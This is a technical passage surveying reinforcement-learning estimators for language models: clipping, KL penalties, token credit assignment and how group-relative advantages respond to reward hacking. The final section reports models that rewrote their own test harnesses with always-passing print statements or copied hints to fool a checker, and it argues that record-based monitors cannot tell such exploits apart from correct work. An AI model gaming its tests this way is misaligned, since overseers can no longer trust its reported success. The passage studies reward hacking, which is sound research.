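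Even when training uses all tokens, it changes the model's predictions mainly at a small share of positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B's next-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. The probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions after DAPO, and at more than 98% after SimpleRL, a more restrictive GRPO recipe. In a small sample of 2,048 tokens from mathematics problems, *What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes 70% of the total change to the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy. But DAPO also overturned some of the base model's confident predictions, and a strict filter that kept only high-entropy tokens would have excluded those positions from training.

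### Clipping, token by token

After the first update on a batch, the policy differs from the one that generated the text. The importance ratio ρ_t corrects for this by giving more weight to tokens that have become more likely and less to tokens that have become less likely. Once a token's probability has moved far enough in the direction of its advantage, clipping stops both the correction and that token's contribution to the update.

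If a token is sampled at a probability of 0.30 and ε = 0.2, the ratio reaches its limits when the token's probability falls to 0.24 or rises to 0.36.

| Advantage | Probability now | Ratio | Value of the clipped term | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.39 | 1.3 | min(1.3, 1.2) = 1.2 | none |
| +1 | 0.21 | 0.7 | min(0.7, 0.8) = 0.7 | raises the probability |
| −1 | 0.21 | 0.7 | min(−0.7, −0.8) = −0.8 | none |
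| −1 | 0.39 | 1.3 | min(−1.3, −1.2) = −1.3 | lowers the probability |

In the first and third rows, the term equals a constant, so it has no gradient. In the other two rows, the token's probability has moved in the direction opposite to the one its advantage favors, which can happen because updates for other tokens change the same weights. These tokens are not clipped, so that the gradient can reverse the change.

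When clipping does not apply, the token's gradient is ρ_t A_t ∇log π(y_t | s_t), so two tokens with the same advantage can have different weights from the second update onwards. The weight ρ_t cannot exceed 1.2 when the advantage is positive. When the advantage is negative, ρ_t cannot fall below 0.8 but has no upper limit, so a single token whose probability has risen sharply can dominate part of an update.

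### Why rare tokens reach the upper limit first

The clipping limits apply to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so they allow a rare token only a tiny absolute change. *DAPO* gives the example of two tokens with positive advantages and old probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. With ε = 0.2, the first token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability exceeds 0.012. The second token's upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so that limit never affects it. The same is true of any token that starts above 0.833.

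The softmax effect makes the difference larger. With the other logits fixed, a token with probability 0.01 reaches a ratio of 1.2 when its logit rises by 0.18, while a token with probability 0.8 needs a rise of 1.79. The gradient on the rare token's logit is also about five times as large. The rare token therefore reaches the clipping limit after very little training on a batch, while the common token may never reach it.

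In DAPO's experiments, the tokens that hit the upper clipping limit had an average probability below 0.2. The policy's entropy also fell quickly under GRPO, until some groups contained nearly identical responses. DAPO concludes that clipping was holding back unlikely tokens while letting common ones become more likely. Its remedy, clip-higher, raises the upper limit to 1.28 but leaves the lower one at 0.8, because loosening that too would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

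The effect of the wider limit compounds across batches. If every batch raised a token's probability by the maximum ratio, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 22 batches with a limit of 1.2 and 16 with a limit of 1.28. Clip-higher kept entropy from collapsing and raised DAPO's AIME score from 36% to 38%, a smaller gain than in *VAPO*.

*Sparse but Critical* compared the two limits using DAPO with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The limit of 1.28 changed the model's predictions at more positions, but the largest changes were smaller. The base model had been confident at more of the changed positions. This fits the arithmetic, since overturning a confident prediction usually means raising the probability of a token that was initially unlikely.

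### GSPO: one ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, blame GRPO's token ratios for training runs that collapse beyond repair. GSPO's single ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s_i = (π_new(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x))^(1/|y_i|)

Here π_old is the policy that sampled the response and π_new is the updated one. Clipping applies to s_i, so either every token of a response contributes or none does. Leaving clipping aside, the gradient is

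(1/G) Σ_i s_i A_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t ∇log π(y_(i,t) | s_(i,t))

All tokens in a response share the weight s_i, but the softmax effect still moves their logits by different amounts. The factor 1/|y_i| also brings back the length bias described earlier.

A batch contains many tokens, so importance weights can correct the batch average even though GRPO draws only one token from each next-token distribution. "Group Sequence Policy Optimization" overstates the problem in its main argument, which is that the weights need many samples from each distribution to work. Token-level weights do add noise, however, and they ignore how the updated policy would have changed the text before each token. GSPO's ratio isn't an exact correction either, because it takes a root of the whole sequence's likelihood ratio.

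The practical evidence is stronger, especially for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. After one update to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 10% of the subnetworks used for the same response had changed, and token ratios fluctuated drastically. GRPO trained properly only when it reused the stored original routing, which takes extra memory and communication. GSPO trained stably without this. With the same computation, it also reached higher training rewards than GRPO and better results on AIME and two programming benchmarks.

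GSPO's clipping limits, 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, apply to the geometric mean of a response's token probability ratios. They therefore allow large changes in the probability of a long response. At the upper limit, the probability of a 1,000-token response can rise by 49%, and that of a 10,000-token response can rise 55-fold. GSPO still clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO.

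GSPO's benefit probably comes from its response-level clipping and not from the weights s_i. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weights from a close variant of GSPO and kept the clipping. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped. With the clipping limits that Zheng and colleagues used, a response with a positive advantage never has a weight above 1.0004, so removing the weights could have little effect.

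### CISPO: a gradient for every token

According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" were rare in the base model but often marked a change of direction in the reasoning. Their probability ratios rose so much in the first update that clipping removed them from the remaining updates on that batch. Each batch was used for 16 updates, so these words missed most of the training. Raising the upper clipping limit, as in DAPO, helped less in this setup.

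CISPO (clipped importance-sampling policy optimization) limits the weight instead of dropping the token. Each token's gradient is

min(ρ_(i,t), 1 + ε) A_(i,t) ∇log π(y_(i,t) | s_(i,t))

The optimizer treats the limited weight as a constant. MiniMax set no effective lower limit. Lambert writes that this method accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance, and that no token loses its gradient.

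Suppose a 1,000-token response has an advantage of +1. One token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.02 since sampling, and the other tokens' probabilities have not changed. The table compares the weight each method gives to each token's gradient, before any division by length. The CISPO cap of 1.28 is illustrative.

| Method | Upper limit | Weight of the rare token | Weight of the other 999 |
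|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| DAPO | 1.28 | 0 | 1 |
| GSPO | 1.0004 | 0 | 0 |
| CISPO | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1 |

In GSPO, if one token's probability doubles in a 1,000-token response and the others stay the same, the ratio for the response is 2^(1/1000) = 1.0007, and clipping removes the entire response from the update. CISPO keeps increasing the rare token's probability, which preserves its learning signal but removes the limit that clipping placed on that increase.

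MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's mathematics problems with the token-level methods GRPO, DAPO and CISPO. CISPO scored higher on the 2024 AIME than the other two after the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO's performance in half the steps.

GSPO discards far more tokens than GRPO and CISPO discards none, yet both have better reported results than GRPO. GRPO's clipping selectively removes rare tokens within a response, and the other two methods do not. The harm from GRPO's clipping may come more from which tokens it removes than from how many.

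### What researchers use in 2026

No single method has clearly become standard. *Glasseek* (October 2026), a recipe for search agents, still builds on GSPO, and *ACLArena* (2026) uses it at every stage of training agents on a series of tasks.

Several proposals try to preserve GSPO's stability without keeping or discarding each response as a whole. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) combines token and response ratios, and *HISPO* (2026) divides a response into segments based on entropy. Others, such as *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) and *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), replace the sudden cutoff with a gradual one. BPCO's limit on the change in a token's probability also lets rare tokens change more.

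A token's ratio measures only how far the policy has moved since sampling, not whether the token helped. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* objects that GSPO's shared ratio obscures token-level credit, but GRPO does not assign such credit either.

### Where the KL penalty enters

PPO, RLOO and GRPO apply the KL penalty in different places (π_ref is the reference model):

- PPO subtracts β log(π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)) from the reward at each token, and GAE carries this cost back to earlier tokens.
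- RLOO adds up these costs over the response and subtracts the total from R_i, so every token shares it equally.
- GRPO adds a penalty to each token's loss, outside the advantage. With u = π_ref/π for the sampled token, the usual penalty is β(u − log u − 1).

In Lv and colleagues' gradient formula, GRPO's penalty adds β(u − 1) to the factor that multiplies ∇log π. This term remains even when clipping removes the term that contains the advantage.

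Suppose a response has five tokens and β = 0.1. The policy and the reference model assign the same probability to every token except the third, which has a probability of 0.50 under the policy and 0.01 under the reference. The log of the ratio is 3.91, so the penalty in PPO and RLOO is 0.1 × 3.91 = 0.39. For GRPO, the ratio of reference to policy probability is u = 0.02, so the factor is 0.1 × (0.02 − 1) = −0.098. The table shows what the penalty adds to each token's gradient factor in the first update, before baselines and length normalization.

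| Algorithm | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (drifted) | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, λ = 1 | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, λ = 0.95 | −0.35 | −0.37 | −0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| RLOO | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| GRPO | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

PPO applies the penalty to the drifted token and to the tokens before it, which may have led to the drift. RLOO also applies it to tokens 4 and 5, which cannot have caused the drift. This does not bias RLOO's gradient, because the penalty is already fixed when the model generates those tokens and therefore acts as a baseline. With λ = 1, PPO and RLOO have the same expected gradient from the penalty and differ only in noise. The penalty also lowers RLOO's baseline for the other responses in the group. In a group of four where the other three have not drifted, this raises the advantage of each of their tokens by 0.13.

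GRPO applies the penalty for drifting from the reference model only at the token where the drift occurs, and this changes the expected gradient. If token 1 leads to a topic on which the model differs strongly from the reference, GRPO's penalty does not make token 1 less likely for that reason, but only reduces the differences at the tokens that follow.

The strength of GRPO's pull also depends on the direction of the drift. If the policy has instead lowered a token from 0.50 to 0.01 and then happens to sample it, the factor is 0.1 × (50 − 1) = +4.9, which is 50 times as strong as before. PPO and RLOO would add only 0.39. Averaged over the tokens the policy might sample, GRPO's penalty contributes

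β Σ_k π_ref(k | s_t) ∇log π(k | s_t)

which is the gradient for imitating the reference model's choices in that state. It pulls hardest towards tokens that the reference model uses and the policy has abandoned.

DAPO and CISPO omit the KL penalty. DAPO argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point, though its experiments also used a rule-based checker to avoid the reward hacking that learned reward models are prone to. Without the penalty, clipping still limits how much each batch can change a token's probability, but nothing penalizes drift that builds up over many batches.

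## Finer-grained credit without a value model

Methods that divide an outcome reward among a response's tokens without a critic need another source of information, such as extra continuations, the policy's own probabilities or the reward model's gradients. Zhang surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models from January 2024 to July 2026, 56 of which propose new methods.

Uniform credit already gives the right gradient on average. Finer credit can reduce the noise around that average or change the average itself. A changed average may still produce a better model, but if it makes the model worse, using more samples will not fix that.

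### Values at segment boundaries

VinePPO samples continuations before and after every reasoning step. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, sample them at fewer points. Their method for short responses, SPO-chain, works as follows:

1. Mark as a cutpoint every token that the policy wrote with a probability below 0.9, because the value is more likely to change where the model was undecided.
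2. End a segment after every five cutpoints.
3. Sample nine continuations from each boundary and average their rewards to get an estimate V̂.
4. Give segment k the advantage A_k = V̂(end of segment) − V̂(start of segment).

If the finished response is given the value R, the segment advantages add up to R − V̂(x), the credit budget. Giving every token its segment's advantage also leaves the expected gradient unchanged, before any division by length, for the same reason as in VinePPO. In the three-token example, with exact values and a segment boundary after the method, the filler and the good method each get +0.3 and a correct answer gets +0.2.

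The 1.1-billion-parameter model RhoMath solved 56.7% of GSM8K test problems when trained with SPO-chain and 45.7% when trained with GRPO. SPO-chain also had higher accuracy after equal training time. Segments of two cutpoints worked slightly better than segments of five, and segments of 100 worked much worse.

Sampling separate continuations from every boundary takes too much compute when responses are long, so SPO-tree reuses its samples. It samples six opening segments for a prompt, six continuations of each, and six endings for each of those, giving 216 responses. The value of a segment is the average reward of the responses that pass through it. Its advantage is this value minus the average value of the segments that share its parent, and the policy trains on all segments with a nonzero advantage.

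Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, later raised to 4,000. The table shows the percentage of 500 MATH problems solved under different token limits at test time.

| Token limit | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

SPO-tree's lead shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8 when the model has enough tokens to finish its answers. The training therefore mainly taught the model to reach its answers in fewer tokens, rather than to solve harder problems.

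### When token weights bias the gradient

Both versions of SPO also apply a mask that limits the policy update to the cutpoints. Whether the mask keeps a token depends on which token the policy sampled, and this dependence can bias the gradient.

Suppose the three-token example has another filler word between the method and the answer. The model writes "so" with probability 0.95 and "thus" with probability 0.05, and the choice has no effect on the answer. After the good method, uniform credit with a baseline of 0.5 averages +0.3 for either word. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the log-odds of "thus" is 0.95 if the model writes "thus" and −0.05 if it writes "so". The expected gradient is therefore

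0.05 × 0.3 × 0.95 − 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0

The mask removes "so" because its probability is above 0.9, and this also removes the second term. The remaining 0.014 makes "thus" more likely after a good method, even though the word has no value. After a bad method, the average credit is −0.3, and the mask makes "thus" less likely.

A better baseline avoids this side effect. The value after the good method is 0.8, so using it as the baseline gives a correct answer a credit of +0.2 and a wrong one −0.8. The average credit is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for both words, with or without the mask. A baseline normally adds no bias because its contribution cancels on average over the tokens the policy might write. Multiplying the credit by a weight that differs between those tokens breaks this cancellation. A weight that depends only on the state, such as entropy, keeps the direction of the update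 within each state but changes how much each state contributes.

In practice, the mask's bias did no visible harm. Guo and colleagues tested the mask with both kinds of credit on GSM8K:

| Credit | All tokens | Cutpoints only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| SPO-chain | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The mask alone raised GRPO's score by 7.9 points and required no extra continuations. Segment advantages added 9.3 points to plain GRPO but only 3.1 to GRPO with the mask, so the mask can provide most of SPO-chain's lead with almost no extra compute. Guo and colleagues suggest that masking near-certain tokens may reduce overfitting, which was severe in their GRPO runs.

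### Credit from the policy's own probabilities

Training changes a policy's probabilities, so comparing them with those of the reference model gives a record of what the policy has learned. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, turn this record into token advantages. They start from a policy π* that maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model in each state:

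π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected reward after writing token a, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and subtracting the average over tokens removes Z(s) and leaves

β log(π*(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)) − β KL(s_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) − V(s_t)

The right side is the token's advantage. VIMPO computes the left side with the current policy in place of π* and uses the result as A_t. These values average to zero in every state, as true advantages do, but the equation holds only for the optimal policy. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every A_t is zero.

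The reward enters through a separate loss, which trains the advantages to add up to the response's credit budget:

L_V = ½ [Σ_t A_t − (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G))]²

VIMPO treats the KL terms in this loss as constants, so a gradient step moves the weights along

β [R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G) − Σ_t A_t] Σ_t ∇log π(y_(i,t) | s_(i,t))

The bracketed term is the same for every token, so new information about the outcome is still credited uniformly. Subtracting Σ_t A_t could reduce the noise, but the correction was probably small because the experiments used a β of 0.0005. At that value, the log-ratios minus the KL terms would have to add up to 1,000 to account for a budget of 0.5.

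Only a second term, a PPO-style update that uses A_t as the advantage, gives different tokens different credit. Suppose training has raised the probability of the good method from 0.5 to 0.6. The good method gets 0.16β and the bad one −0.24β, regardless of the answer. Averaged over tokens, and ignoring clipping and scaling, this term follows the gradient of KL(s_t). It pushes the policy further from the reference model in the direction the policy has already moved, which helps if earlier updates were right but otherwise amplifies their errors. In the ablation, adding the term sped up training and greatly increased the KL divergence.

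Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 54,400 mathematics problems. VIMPO averaged 39.5% on four benchmarks and GRPO 37.4%, with the largest gain on the 2025 AIME (20.8% against 17.6%). After 200 steps with a quarter of the rewards flipped at random, VIMPO averaged 35.9% and GRPO 32.2%. VIMPO's signal builds up over many batches, so it should be less sensitive to individual wrong rewards. But each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers tuned VIMPO's two coefficients without tuning the learning rate for either method. A higher learning rate might have given GRPO some of VIMPO's speed. VIMPO also needs the full next-token distributions of the policy and the reference model, which can add noticeable overhead for large models or long responses.

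#### Weights that depend only on position

Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, adapt generalized advantage estimation to GRPO. Without a critic there are no changes in predicted value to add up, so GRPO-λ puts the response's group advantage A_i in place of each one. In the first update, token t then gets

A_i (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(|y_i|−t)) = A_i (1 − λ^(|y_i|−t+1)) / (1 − λ)

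This preserves the sign of A_i but not the sum over tokens. The weight depends only on a token's distance from the end of the response, so it does not identify decisive steps. With λ = 0.99, it is 1 for the last token, 64 for a token 100 places earlier and close to 100 for tokens far from the end. This dependence on position can also bias the gradient, much as length normalization does.

Parthasarathi and colleagues also tried a variant that instead gives tokens more weight the later they appear in the response. The two variants performed similarly on average. If opposite weightings work about equally well, the gains probably don't come from better credit for particular tokens.

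Those gains averaged 1.2 to 5.8 points over five mathematics benchmarks, for four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The 7B model scored 42.9% with GRPO and 45.1% with GRPO-λ, and the researchers noticed no significant difference in training time. GRPO-λ also clamps negative advantages to −0.1, which weakens the penalty for wrong responses. This made the policy drift much further from the reference model, so the token weights may not explain the whole improvement.

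### Credit from the reward model's gradients

A learned reward model offers more than its score, because backpropagation can show how the score would change if the text changed slightly. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use this to reweight GRPO's advantages. Their method, DATC, has four steps:

1. The frozen reward model scores each response, and GRPO computes the response's advantage A_i as usual.
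2. One backward pass through the reward model gives the gradient of the score with respect to the vector that represents each token.
3. DATC combines this gradient with the policy's probabilities to get d_t, the predicted rate at which the score would rise if the policy made y_t more likely.
4. It multiplies A_i by a weight that is larger where the update should raise the score most.

The resulting advantage is

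A_(i,t) = A_i |y_i| exp(A_i d_t/τ) / Σ_u exp(A_i d_u/τ)

where τ controls how concentrated the weights are. The experiments keep most of them between 0.25 and 4. The weights are positive and average 1, so DATC preserves the sign of A_i and the sum of the advantages. It does not preserve the expected gradient.

In the three-token example, GRPO's advantage is +1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose d_t is +1 for the filler, 0 for the method and −1 for the answer, and τ = 1. The filler then gets +2.00 in correct responses and −0.27 in wrong ones. Half of the responses are correct, so its average credit is +0.86, although its true advantage is 0. A different filler word with a negative d_t would average below zero, so training would favour the first word. A better baseline cannot fix this, because the baseline of 0.5 is already the exact value before the filler.

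The shift is useful if the gradients correctly predict which words raise the score. Hu and colleagues prove that DATC's predicted gain is at least as large as GRPO's in a simplified model where each position's logits can change independently. But this prediction comes from the same gradients, so the proof does not show that the actual score rises faster.

In the experiments, four models were trained on 2,000 general instructions. The table shows the percentage of their responses that a GPT-4.1 judge preferred to reference responses on two sets of open-ended prompts. DATC's figures are averages over three runs.

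| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.4 | 49.6 | 28.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 9.7 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.6 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 9.4 |

For Qwen3-14B-Instruct, both gains are smaller than the standard deviation across DATC's runs. The gain for Qwen3-14B-Base is large, and it also showed up in a human evaluation. Seven evaluators compared responses from four methods to 120 prompts, and DATC won on 78 prompts and GRPO on 20.

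Two controls with Qwen3-14B-Base show that the placement of the weights matters. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the weights within each response, the AlpacaEval score fell to 32.6%, below GRPO's. When they ignored the direction of the gradients and used only their size, it fell to 1.5%, compared with 7.0% before reinforcement learning. In that version, tokens with large gradients got extra credit in good responses and less blame in bad ones. Unlikely tokens tend to have the largest gradients, so training probably made them more common regardless of quality. Weights that preserve the sign and the sum can evidently still introduce a harmful bias.

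DATC increased total GPU time by between 5.7% and 9.1%. It requires a differentiable reward model with the same vocabulary as the policy, so it cannot be used when a program checks the answers.

### Matched compute and tuned baselines

Sampling more responses per update also reduces the noise of uniform credit, so finer credit is only worthwhile if it helps more than the extra responses would. If SPO-chain splits a response into four equal segments and samples nine continuations from the start of each, the continuations use as many tokens as 9 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 22.5 complete responses, all of which GRPO could train on.

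The equal-time comparison on GSM8K accounts for this extra time, and SPO-chain still outperformed GRPO. But GRPO's validation accuracy had levelled off early, so training on more responses to the same problems may have helped little. The comparison also used GRPO without the mask, so a more demanding test would give GRPO both the mask and the same training time.

Zhang found no paper that systematically tests whether a fixed compute budget is better used on many responses with uniform credit or on fewer with finer credit, but conjectures that finer credit becomes more worthwhile as responses get longer. In Zhang's audit of 42 papers, only 19 fully matched their baselines' model, data and budget. Ten repeated their training runs, including one of the 15 papers on reasoning, and 21 reported no measure of uncertainty. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for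 the whole field.

Comparisons with a good critic are also scarce. Guo and colleagues took their PPO results from the VinePPO experiments, where the critic's predictions were poor. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare VIMPO with a carefully tuned PPO or VAPO. The main comparisons for GRPO-λ and DATC are with GRPO.

DATC has the strongest evidence that better placement of credit caused its gains, because shuffling the same weights removed the gains. It also adds so little computation that using the same amount for more sampling would probably not match them. However, this evidence comes from one model trained with a learned reward model. For mathematics with a checker, SPO's gain over GRPO with the mask is 3.1 points on one small model, and the results for VIMPO and GRPO-λ do not show that either method finds the tokens that mattered.

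## How group-relative advantages respond to an exploit

Every estimator described so far takes the outcome reward as given. If a response earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, the update reinforces it like any other success. Earning reward this way is called reward hacking, and a response that does it is called an exploit.

### Proxy reward and true reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write R for the proxy reward, which training uses, and R* for the true reward, which measures what the designers want. J(π) and J*(π) are the averages of these rewards under policy π. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π' with

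J(π') > J(π) and J*(π') < J*(π)

A proxy reward is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π' improves the proxy reward but worsens the true reward. If the set contains every possible policy, including those that choose at random, two rewards avoid this only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. Almost any imperfect reward is therefore hackable in principle, but the definition does not cover whether training will find the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than a chosen base policy.

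*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a proxy that gives one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer. Careful responses are correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, while hasty ones are always short but correct only 10% of the time. The proxy therefore averages 1.10 for hasty responses and 1.01 for careful ones. If the true reward gives correctness nine times the weight of brevity, it averages 0.19 for hasty responses and 0.83 for careful ones. The simulated policy started with 45% careful responses, 5% hasty ones and 50% that earned nothing. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and the exact policy gradient all ended with hasty responses, so computing the gradient exactly does not prevent the exploit.

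### What the training record leaves out

If a checker returns 1 or 0, the average reward is p, the share of responses it accepts. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are exploits. If the checker accepts every correct response, the model's accuracy is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the average reward doubles, but accuracy falls from 28% to 24%.

PPO, GRPO and RLOO compute their advantages from R, so none of them can distinguish an exploit from a correct response with the same reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that even a complete record of training, including every response, probability and gradient, would not reveal the difference. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so with the same checker it runs identically whether every accepted response is correct or some are exploits. A monitor that relies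 on the record therefore raises its alarm equally often in both cases. For the same reason, no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer exploits without also risking correct responses.

The proof assumes that any accepted response could be wrong, which rules out guarantees. People can still make good guesses using information that isn't in the checker, such as the fact that a program should not rewrite its own tests.

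Moya and colleagues also showed how far reward and accuracy can diverge. Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, had to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was an exploit. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

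The outcome also depends on the initial share of exploits among accepted responses. In simpler simulated tasks, accuracy improved when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%. Exploits contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training can reinforce them more as they become more common.

The choice of estimator still determines how strongly the update reinforces an exploit and what happens to the other responses in its group.

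### One exploit in a group of eight

Suppose k of G responses earn a reward of 1, all of them exploits, and the rest earn 0. The mean is k/G, so each exploit's centred advantage is 1 − k/G. Dividing by the sample standard deviation, which uses G − 1 in its denominator, gives

A = √((G − 1)(G − k) / (G k))

For a group of eight, the advantages of each exploit are:

| Exploits in the group | Reward minus group mean | Leave-one-out (RLOO) | Divided by standard deviation (GRPO) |
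|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a group of eight, a lone exploit's centred advantage is 1.75 times that of each exploit when there are four. Dividing by the group's standard deviation raises this ratio to 2.65, so normalization gives rare exploits an extra boost. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that no advantage normalized in this way can exceed (G − 1)/√G in size, which is 2.47 for a group of eight, and the lone exploit reaches this limit.

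Rare honest successes get the same boost, so removing the division to restrain exploits would also weaken the boost to honest successes. Exploits can also reduce an honest success's advantage. If one response in the group solves the problem honestly and three others reach a reward of 1 by cheating, the honest solution's advantage drops from 2.47 to 0.94.

An exploit gets the largest advantage when it is the only one in its group, but four exploits in a group get a larger total advantage (3.74). A rare exploit is also missing from most groups. If the model produces it 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight responses contain at least one.

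An exploit's advantage is largest when the rest of the group fails, which may help explain a pattern reported in *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026). Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on LeetCode problems and let the models overwrite the function that runs the tests. Both models tried this from the start, but their solutions failed the checks in their own rewritten tests. They went back to trying to solve the problems legitimately for about 15 steps, with little success. Then they returned to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that always passed, and this soon dominated training.

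On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never relapsed, but Llama relapsed. When the researchers capped how many correct responses could contribute to each update, both models relapsed sooner. Models are evidently more likely to exploit when honest solutions are rarely rewarded. But subtracting the group mean alone also gives a successful response a larger advantage when others fail, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

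### Small differences between failures

*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) tests this more directly, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3. When every response in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by length. In Yu's example of such a group, the rewards lie between −0.30 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Subtracting the mean gives advantages within about ±0.12. Dividing by the standard deviation increases them to about ±1.4, as large as in a group with real successes, so the update strongly reinforces the shortest wrong answer.

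Qwen2.5-1.5B solved about 71.5% of GSM8K problems before training. After 40 steps of GRPO, it solved 8.0% on average over four runs, with responses of roughly 3 to 18 tokens. In one run without the division, it solved 71.8%. On MATH, a 7-billion-parameter model ended at 0% with the division and 67.5% without it, in one run each. Ignoring groups in which every response was wrong or every response was right also prevented the collapse, and the smaller model reached 75.4% on GSM8K. Filtering worked only when it was based on correctness. A filter based on total reward kept the groups in which every response was wrong, because the responses had different length penalties, and accuracy fell to 4.0%.

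This collapse is not reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it, because the proxy reward fell too. The penalty never exceeds 0.3, so a model with 71.5% accuracy has an average reward of at least 0.415, while one with 8.0% accuracy has at most 0.08. Dividing by the standard deviation changed the objective so much that training lowered the reward it was supposed to raise. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) formalizes the same amplification for agents that act over several turns and rarely succeed.

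### How an exploit shifts the baseline

An exploit also changes the advantages of the honest responses in its group. Suppose a reward model scores three honest responses 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.47. Adding an exploit that scores 1.0 raises the mean to 0.6.

| Response | Reward | Advantage without the exploit | Advantage with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best honest | 0.6 | +0.13 | 0 |
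| Middle honest | 0.5 | +0.03 | −0.10 |
| Worst honest | 0.3 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Exploit | 1.0 | – | +0.40 |

The update no longer reinforces any honest response. The best one still earns 0.1 more reward than the middle one, but the standard deviation that divides this difference rises from 0.15 to 0.29, so the gap between their advantages shrinks from 0.65 to 0.34.

*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the shift as a distortion of the group baseline. With centred advantages, however, the shift does not make the gradient of the proxy wrong, because the exploit is a separate sample. Since probabilities must add up to 1, other responses become less likely if the exploit becomes more likely.

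Correcting an exploit's advantage without correcting the baseline makes the baseline a source of bias, as SPO's token mask does. Suppose a monitor recognizes the exploit and sets its advantage to zero. The honest responses keep advantages of 0, −0.10 and −0.30, so the update can only make them less likely, and some of the probability they lose may go to exploits. If the monitor instead changes the exploit's reward to 0.3 before the algorithm computes the mean, the mean falls to 0.425. The honest advantages become +0.175, +0.075 and −0.125, and the exploit's becomes −0.125.

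#### Weighting rewards by reliability

STAR-GRPO builds on this point by scoring each response twice, once with the training reward and once with a second assessment called the anchor. The further the training reward exceeds the anchor, the lower the response's reliability w, a number between 0 and 1. STAR-GRPO uses these weights to estimate the group's baseline, then caps the size of each advantage at w. Finally, it scales down the whole update if most of the group looks unreliable.

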